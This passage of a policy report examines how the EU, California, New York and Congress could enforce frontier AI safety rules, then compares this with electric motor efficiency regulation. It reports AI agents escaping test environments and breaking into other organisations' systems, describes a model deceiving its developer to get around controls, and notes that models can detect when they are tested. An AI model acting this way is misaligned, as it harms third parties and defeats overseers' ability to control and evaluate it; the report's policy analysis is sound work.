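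The Commission's safest course is probably to build a case around a company's general practices. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe, and both signed the code. The Commission could argue that an escape is evidence of poor risk assessment or security across the company, including for the models it sells. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could still defend itself by showing that it keeps experiments separate from commercial products.

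The companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct that predates its power to do so. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the incidents in May and July. The Commission could still look for failures that continued into August, or for false or incomplete answers to its later requests.

A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. But Lagodinsky called the Commission's plan to judge each incident separately "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to publish its interpretation of the exemption, and thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the broad reading prevailed. Publishing an interpretation would help companies plan, though the courts could still reject it.

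### Who does the checking

The AI Office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began.

The unit has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a copyright request. That may be enough to read the replies, but a single evaluation of a frontier model could occupy much of the team for weeks. The unit has much stronger powers behind it than Britain's institute but far fewer technical staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but should get more political backing, resources and expertise.

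The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps the AI Office. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but European officials spent months waiting for it, according to Stan. Since August, the Commission's new powers have allowed it to set a deadline.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also provides expertise. Most members work at universities, and all serve renewable 24-month terms. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself.

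Besides giving advice, the panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. The alert allows the office to demand information, evaluate the model or require safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. One third of the members, or 20 people, can authorise a request for information. The Commission may also hire panel members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure. But most members have other jobs, so the panel can't replace full-time staff.

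Mätzler reported that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from businesses that build on a model. These channels may uncover more incidents than several extra inspectors would, because an employee who saw a test go wrong can report it even if the company doesn't.

### What an order can achieve after the model has gone

An investigation may take longer than a model stays in use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or have shut down the model and now use a different one. An order to withdraw the old model would then achieve nothing, and neither would an order to withdraw a model the company never released.

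Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The first claim conflicts with the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But Scannell has a point about enforcement, because the main penalty for ignoring such a requirement is a fine.

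Suppose the company with $50 billion in turnover earns $10 billion of it in the EU, and all those sales depend on one model. Withdrawing the model for two months would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, slightly more than the maximum fine. If it considered only those two figures, it might prefer to defy the order. But it could probably keep many customers by offering an older model, and continued defiance would invite further fines and damage its dealings with European governments.

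A fine punishes what the company did, so it doesn't depend on the model still being in use. It can deter the next breach, but it doesn't set rules for how the company runs its next test. Pandit thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent future incidents. He suggests that regulators spell out the safeguards they might require, such as cutting models off from the internet until a company has solved its safety problems. They could also examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have followed the code, under which both companies agreed to reassess risks after a serious incident.

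An order about a company's testing practices would still apply after the company replaced a model, if the Commission worded it to cover successors. But the Commission can issue such an order only where the Act applies, so a company could challenge an order about unreleased models on the same grounds as a fine.

A settlement could avoid some of that argument. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. A company might promise, for example, to run hacking tests only on isolated machines and to let an outside expert inspect them every three months. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case. The company would still write its own commitment, as it does in a safety framework, but it could not drop it by publishing a new version.

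Facebook's settlement with the FTC worked in much the same way, and the large fine came seven years after the binding order. The Commission would have to check compliance much faster, because a developer may replace its models several times a year.

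## California, New York and the fight over federal law

California has the first American law written specifically for the safety of frontier models. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It explicitly requires large developers to manage the risks of models they use only internally, so it avoids the EU's difficulty over whether such models are covered. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

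### The two California bills

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled text of the first bill, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the signed text of the second.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, and some modified versions | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
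| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company followed it | A description of how the company approaches ten subjects |
| Release | Banned if the risk of catastrophic harm is "unreasonable" | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | The company must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
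| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the model's computing, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
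| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a model, a developer would have needed security against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that let others repeat the tests.

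The bill held developers to a standard of "reasonable care". A court applying it could have compared a company's safety plan with those of companies with similar models. Industry practice would thus have helped set the legal standard, much as Wildeford's optimistic account predicts.

If a company had violated the bill and someone was hurt, the attorney general could have sought damages, punitive damages and a court order as well as a fine. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the fine could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. But these fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat. SB 53's fines are much smaller, but they don't require anyone to have been harmed, so the state can fine a company just for failing to publish a required document.

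Newsom agreed in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared AI models to electric motors, made a similar objection.

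Neither reason explains why he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold and also applies regardless of how customers use a model. The more important change was in what the law required of developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the controversy over SB 1047, state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), Newsom's office presented SB 53 as a law that would protect the public and help the industry grow.

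### Was the compromise worth it?

To get a law passed, Wiener dropped the power to stop a dangerous release, the yearly audit, the shutdown requirement and the large fines. He also dropped a proposed Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved yearly updates to the rules that determined which models the law covered.

The case against the compromise is that these were the parts most likely to prevent a disaster. A company can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing a weak safety programme. The audits under SB 1047 would have begun in January 2026, months before AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. An auditor might have noticed that the test environments were insecure. Political opinion also shifted quickly that year, so supporters might have got a stronger law by holding out.

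Supporters of a stronger law didn't have the votes to override a veto. SB 1047 passed the Senate 30 to 9 and the Assembly 48 to 16. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, so supporters were six votes short in the Assembly. The realistic alternative was to wait for a new governor in January 2027.

The ban on unreasonably risky releases would also have been hard to enforce. Current tests can't prove that a model is safe, so a developer could have disputed the meaning of "unreasonable" for years. By contrast, a court can quickly decide whether a company published its framework.

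The compromise looks better as a first step than as a final law. It gave California some enforceable duties at least a year earlier than the alternative, and the legislature can add to them, which it may already be trying to do. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The shutdown plans would revive a version of a provision in SB 1047.

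### How California punishes a broken promise

SB 53 is the clearest American case of a voluntary practice becoming law. In the law's opening findings, the legislature says that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company chooses most of the commitments in its framework, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

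Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, but the company releases a model without that testing. If it had made the promise only at Seoul, it would face bad publicity. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the consumer law that the FTC enforces, SB 53 doesn't require the statement to matter to customers, so a lie about how well a company guards its model weights could break the law.

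#### Writing less, or rewriting

The law's weakness is that a company can promise less. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and security, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. If the company in the example had promised to use outside experts "where appropriate", the attorney general would have a much harder case.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose it drops its promise of outside testing on 1 March and releases a model without that testing on 5 March. It could argue that it followed the framework then in force and had until 31 March to publish the change. The attorney general might reply that only the published version counts, and the law's text doesn't clearly settle the point. In either case, a company may change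 its framework if it publishes the change first, so a retreat like Anthropic's from its promise to pause could be lawful.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it creates evidence. Anyone can compare an old framework with a new one and read why the company changed it. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If the company blacks out part of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. The law still allows ordinary negligence suits, and a person harmed by a model could use some of these documents in one.

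Employees are another source of evidence. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. In court, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then needs "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers few people. An engineer outside the safety team who saw a test go wrong would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

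SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, and the public gets only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. The law also gives no official the right to test a model. SB 1047 would at least have let the attorney general see the full safety plan and audit report on request.

The fine is too small to deter a large company by itself. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. A lawsuit could do more damage than the fine, because a finding that a company lied about safety would matter to investors, business customers and other regulators. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

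#### Would the law have caught the 2026 incidents?

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that OpenAI and Anthropic may not have had to report that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, and the result is death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that more than 50 people die or are seriously hurt, or property losses exceed $1 billion
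- a company loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke this

No deaths or injuries from the break-ins have been reported. Only the last kind might apply, and a company could argue that its model misunderstood its instructions and didn't deceive anyone. SB 1047 would have covered the incidents more easily. Its definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the company would have had 72 hours to report.

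California could instead check whether the companies followed their own frameworks, which must cover the risks of internal use. The result would depend on what each company had written in its framework.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how such a case might go. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking ability. The group argued that, under the company's framework, this rating required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

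OpenAI was interpreting a framework that it had written and could change, a weakness critics had predicted. But the watchdog could make its accusation only because the framework and the model's safety report were both public.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stronger bill than SB 53. It banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

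New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the attorney general brings the cases, and the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York kept two improvements on SB 53. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience supervising banks and insurers, will oversee them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both states generally require actual harm before an incident counts, which limits the benefit of the faster deadline.

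Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the three states' agreement on the basic approach as a sign of consensus on requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks.

### The attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and Congress can use it to block state rules even if it puts little in their place.

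Republicans in Congress first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. Because it risked breaking the Senate's rules for budget bills, a committee rewrote it to make compliance a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were seeking support for another version. That attempt also failed.

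President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some broadband money. The order also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, and the White House published its recommendations to Congress in March.

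The debate changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the shift remarkable and most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the risks and trying to preempt state safety laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety duties with three years of preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override all three state frontier laws.

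Preemption can also turn a binding rule back into a voluntary one. California's SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems produce. According to a guide from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would have partly overridden that law and asked NIST to develop voluntary standards instead.

#### One rule or fifty?

AI companies want a single national rule because they sell the same model in every state. From January 2027, a developer that discovers a serious incident will have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. It will probably follow the shorter deadline everywhere. Developers can manage two states' rules, but fifty states could each have their own definition of an incident, reporting form and office to contact. The strictest state could also set the rule in practice for people in other states, who didn't elect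 its legislators.

This complaint is strongest when it comes from small developers. Trahan's guide gives the example of California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law has no size threshold, so a start-up has to comply just as Google does.

The states answer that companies are asking them to defer to a federal law that doesn't exist. When Newsom signed SB 53, he said that California could shape good AI policy "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Under the law, California can let companies follow a future federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

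The argument about small firms is much weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, because New York and California put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three state laws are also very similar. California does accept part of the industry's reasoning. SB 53 bars the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk, presumably because hundreds of local versions would be a nuisance.

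Uniformity has value, and the dispute is mainly about what the states should get in return for it. In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI objected to the June draft, saying, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

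In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have overridden new state duties only on the subjects it covered, but those still included the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

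### What the three federal bills would make binding

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, which the article calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

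| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Before release | No general approval needed | The government must approve the model | The model must meet federal safety standards |
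| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on the pace of development, and liability to third parties |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would impose duties that increase with a company's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as in California, but it would also have to meet federal minimum requirements. They would also need a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

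If that organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

The July bill's penalties would be far larger than California's because they would grow every day. A company that failed to report an incident for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the 45 days, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The bill's definition of a critical incident also included loss of control even if no one was hurt, so it would fit the 2026 break-ins better than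 SB 53's does.

The weak point of the bill's verification scheme is that developers hire their own verifiers, which gives the verifiers a reason to keep their clients happy. The bill addressed this by licensing verifiers and asking Congress's auditors to report each year on the verifiers' independence. The standard verifiers would apply is also vague. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and a developer can nearly always describe enormous benefits.

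The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would simplify enforcement. Under a fining system, the regulator has to discover a breach and prove it. If every release needs approval, releasing a model without it is a violation in itself, and the public release of a major model is impossible to hide. But an overcautious or politically motivated regulator could delay good models without having to prove anything.

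Something like this already happens informally. The Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would in effect formalise this practice. A company refused permission under a statute could at least find out which test it had failed.

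Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company hacked by a rival's AI agent could seek compensation from the agent's developer. This addresses the harms that reputation and consumer law handle worst. The bill would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or the resources it puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight of that development. Limits on resources would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure abilities.

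Jacobs said the bill was meant to ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company’s promise", and called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, also wanted to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

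The bill would need a great deal of money and staff, since the testing centre has a budget of only $10 million and evaluators would have to understand every frontier developer's systems. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

None of the three bills is close to passing. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again. Democrats will then take control, but most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. New York's law will have taken effect on 1 January.

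## Electric motors: the comparison and the actual record

California's SB 53 covers frontier models regardless of how customers use them, and the three federal bills would also regulate models directly. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google Brain and Coursera, thinks this approach is a basic mistake and compares it to regulating electric motors because somebody might put one in a bomb. But governments have regulated motors for decades, and Europe's efficiency rules for them began as a voluntary agreement.

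### Ng's argument

*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, says lawmakers should distinguish a technology from its applications. The electric motor is a technology because people can use it for almost anything, while a blender or an electric car is an application. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a blender, such as a user touching the blades, and require protection against it. This isn't possible for the motor alone, because most of its dangers depend on what somebody builds around it.

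Ng repeated the comparison in Time in August 2024, when the California bill SB 1047 was close to the governor's desk. A motor can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. He argued that AI developers are in the same position, as are the makers of computers and pencils. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) considers a law that would hold motor makers liable for every harmful use, and argues that they would either close or make motors too small to be useful. The law might prevent some guided bombs, but the public would also lose dialysis machines.

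Ng rejects training compute as a measure of risk for a similar reason. He told the senators that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but that either could run the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Likewise, a small AI model can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation. He would scale a company's duties to the risk of its application and the number of people it reaches, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face stricter rules than a research project with 100 users.

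Ng still supports regulating AI in medical devices, lending and self-driving cars. He asked the Senate to make large platforms give relevant information to researchers and journalists, and to fund agencies such as NIST to study catastrophic risks. But he thinks rules for the technology itself would mostly protect big companies, and he accuses some of them of exaggerating the dangers to "pull up the ladder" behind them.

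Andrew Ng's position has barely changed since. In a 2026 letter, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he backed federal preemption of state laws that limit AI development. That September, he called warnings of human extinction "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

### Where motor safety rules apply

Ng is largely right about motor safety, since most of the rules apply to the finished product. Standards for kitchen appliances cover exposed blades and electric shocks. Regulators review dialysis machines as medical devices. The EU's Machinery Directive requires guards on dangerous moving parts, but it excludes electric motors by name and leaves them to a separate law on low-voltage equipment.

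But some dangers come from the motor itself, whatever it drives, and governments regulate the motor to address them. The low-voltage law covers faults such as poor insulation and overheating. A motor for a refinery must meet explosion-protection rules, because a spark can ignite gas whether the motor is turning a pump or a fan. Aviation regulators certify engines separately from the aircraft they go into, and in 2020 Europe's aviation agency certified its first electric engine.

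Governments even control some motor equipment based on its performance, which is close to what Ng objects to in AI laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, lists certain electronic drives that can run a motor at 600 hertz or more. Centrifuges that enrich uranium need such drives, but so do some ordinary industrial machines. Exporters need permission for either use, because nobody can tell from the drive what the buyer intends.

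### The European makers' agreement

Regulators addressed efficiency, a separate subject from safety, by regulating the motor itself. Every motor loses some electricity as heat. Motors in the EU used 1,067 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2005, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 640/2009* (2009), so even small improvements save a lot of electricity.

More efficient motors existed, but few people bought them. The European Commission's *Full Impact Assessment* (2009) found that companies that built motors into other equipment accounted for 80–90% of sales. Those companies wanted cheap motors because their customers paid for the electricity. Even factories that bought their own motors often had separate budgets for equipment and running costs.

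These buyers were passing up a good investment. For an 11-kilowatt motor that ran 4,000 hours a year, the assessment's figures put the extra price of a high-efficiency model at €225 and the electricity saved at about €109 a year. The better motor therefore paid for itself in about two years, and it lasted 15. (The assessment gives its payback periods in months, but its own prices and electricity costs show that it meant years.)

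In 1999 the Commission and CEMEP, the association of European motor makers, agreed on three efficiency classes for common motors between 1.1 and 90 kilowatts. Most motors on the market were in the lowest class, EFF3. EFF2 motors would lose about 20% less energy than the average motor of the time, and EFF1 motors up to 40% less. *Motor makers agree efficiency deal with EC* reported that 21 leading suppliers agreed to put the class on each motor's nameplate. The makers also agreed to cut their sales of EFF3 motors to half the 1998 level by 2003.

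Paolo Bertoldi, the Commission official who negotiated the deal, warned that the EU would legislate if the makers failed. Gerald Kuhnemund of CEMEP argued that a voluntary agreement was more efficient than a law, but conceded that the makers would not have committed to eliminating EFF3 motors without the Commission's intervention.

The motor manufacturers' agreement could have broken competition law, because competitors were agreeing to sell less of a product. The Commission examined it and approved it in May 2000, according to Agence Europe's *Voluntary agreement between European manufacturers of electric motors* (2000). The American AI companies that want to slow down together have no such approval.

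The makers beat their target two years early. *Europe's motor buyers adopt Eff2 but spurn Eff1* reported CEMEP sales figures that show the change for motors with four magnetic poles, the most common type.

| Class | Share of sales, 1998 | Share of sales, 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EFF3 (least efficient) | 68.4% | 16.1% |
| EFF2 | 29.5% | 80.5% |
| EFF1 (most efficient) | 2.1% | 3.4% |

The target was easy to meet because an EFF2 motor cost only 2–3% more than an EFF3 motor. An EFF1 motor cost about 15% more than an EFF2. The makers had promised to sell fewer EFF3 motors, the least efficient class, but had set no target for EFF1, the most efficient, so most customers moved up only one class. By 2007 EFF1 motors had levelled off at 10–12% of European sales, according to *Europe's motor-makers decide to back mandatory efficiency levels*. The Commission later suggested that the least efficient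 motors might have disappeared even without the promise.

### From a voluntary label to a legal minimum

The United States did things in a different order. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 set a legal minimum efficiency, similar to Europe's EFF1, for most general-purpose motors between 1 and 200 horsepower, starting in October 1997. By 2007 almost all general-purpose induction motors in America met it, compared with about one in nine in Europe.

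American makers then used a voluntary label to go beyond the law. In 2001 their trade association, NEMA, introduced the NEMA Premium label for motors that lose about 15% less energy than the law allowed. These motors had more than 10% of the American market within a year and about a quarter by 2007. In December 2007 Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which made the premium level compulsory for most general-purpose motors from December 2010.

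While the older minimum stayed in force, the label let makers and buyers try the better motors for several years before anyone had to use them. This looks like a better use of a voluntary scheme than Europe's, which had no legal minimum beneath it. The comparison is imperfect because some American electricity companies also paid customers to buy efficient motors.

Imports helped change European motor makers' minds about legislation. In about 2002 Jean Candel of the manufacturer Leroy Somer told a conference that the voluntary agreement was "not enough", and some CEMEP members wanted a legal minimum to keep out inefficient foreign motors. CEMEP itself backed a legal minimum in 2007, at the EFF1 level. The Commission rejected another round of self-regulation partly because companies outside an agreement could gain an advantage over those that kept it, and noted that industry had asked for a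 "level playing field".

The makers still disagreed about how high the minimum should be. CEMEP opposed a compulsory move to the class above EFF1 because that would end a market that mattered to its members. ABB and Grundfos, two large manufacturers, wanted the higher class sooner so that they would have to redesign their motors and factories only once. The Commission's compromise let makers sell the less efficient motor if it came with a variable-speed drive, which saves energy by slowing the motor when it has less work to do.

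The law uses international efficiency classes. IE1 corresponds roughly to EFF2 and IE2 to EFF1, while IE3 and IE4 are more efficient than any class in the voluntary scheme. The 2009 regulation set the first three steps below, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1781* (2019) set the last two.

| From | Minimum for most motors in the EU |
| --- | --- |
| June 2011 | IE2, for motors from 0.75 to 375 kilowatts |
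| January 2015 | IE3, or IE2 with a variable-speed drive, from 7.5 kilowatts |
| January 2017 | The same, from 0.75 kilowatts |
| July 2021 | IE3 from 0.75 to 1,000 kilowatts, and IE2 for smaller motors down to 0.12 kilowatts |
| July 2023 | IE4, for many motors from 75 to 200 kilowatts |

IEA 4E, an international programme on efficient equipment, points out that since 2021 makers have not been able to use a drive to make up for a less efficient motor.

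Europe's record partly supports both expectations about voluntary schemes. Under the agreement, manufacturers got used to measuring and labelling their motors, and the disappointing sales figures helped the Commission argue for a law. But CEMEP had joined only on condition that the scheme stayed voluntary, and Europe's legal minimum came almost 14 years after America's. The agreement may not have caused the whole delay, since the EU had no general law for setting such minimums until 2005.

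### The power lost in one motor

A motor's efficiency, *η*, is its mechanical output divided by its electrical input. A motor with output *P* therefore draws *P*/*η* and loses

*P* × (1/*η* − 1).

For a four-pole motor with an output of 7.5 kilowatts, the regulations set a minimum efficiency of 88.7% in class IE2 and 90.4% in class IE3. A motor at the IE2 minimum loses 7.5 × (1/0.887 − 1), or about 0.955 kilowatts.

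| Class | Minimum efficiency | Power drawn | Power lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IE2 | 88.7% | 8.46 kW | 955 W |
| IE3 | 90.4% | 8.30 kW | 796 W |
| IE4 (not compulsory at this size) | 92.6% | 8.10 kW | 599 W |

Moving from IE2 to IE3 saves 159 watts, or a sixth of the loss. If the motor runs at full load for 4,000 hours a year, that comes to about 636 kilowatt-hours, worth €76 at €0.12 per kilowatt-hour. A factory manager could easily ignore that amount, but the Commission's study estimated that Europe had 110 million motors. In 2009 the Commission expected its regulation to save 135 terawatt-hours by 2020. A later review put the saving at 57 terawatt-hours a year by 2020, rising to 102 by 2030. The benefits came more slowly than officials had predicted, even though the saving per motor is easy to calculate.

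### Why officials can enforce this rule

An official can read the required efficiency for any covered motor from a table. To check a model, a national authority tests one unit with a standard method. The 2009 regulation allows for measurement error by letting losses exceed the limit by up to 15% in motors up to 150 kilowatts. If the first unit fails, the authority tests three more, chosen at random, and uses their average.

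The allowance is quite generous. An IE3 motor of 7.5 kilowatts may lose 9.6% of the power it draws, and the 15% allowance raises that limit to 11.04%. A motor can therefore pass with a measured efficiency of 88.96%, barely above the IE2 minimum of 88.7%. In principle, a maker could get something close to an IE2 motor through an IE3 check. But everyone knows the allowance in advance, which leaves little to dispute after the test. Governments have no agreed pass mark of this kind for dangerous abilities in AI models.

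The sanction is also simple. The EU could ultimately ban trade in products that broke the rules, according to *EUP Lot 11 Motors Final Report* (De Almeida, Ferreira and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Commission. Complying costs much less than losing the EU market. According to the impact assessment, a maker could raise a motor from IE1 to IE2 just by using better steel.

A motor also stays much the same after the test. The 2019 regulation deals with the main exceptions by banning software updates that would make a product break the rules, and products "designed to be able to detect they are being tested" and change their performance. The second ban would be less useful for AI, because models can often detect a test even though nobody designed them to.

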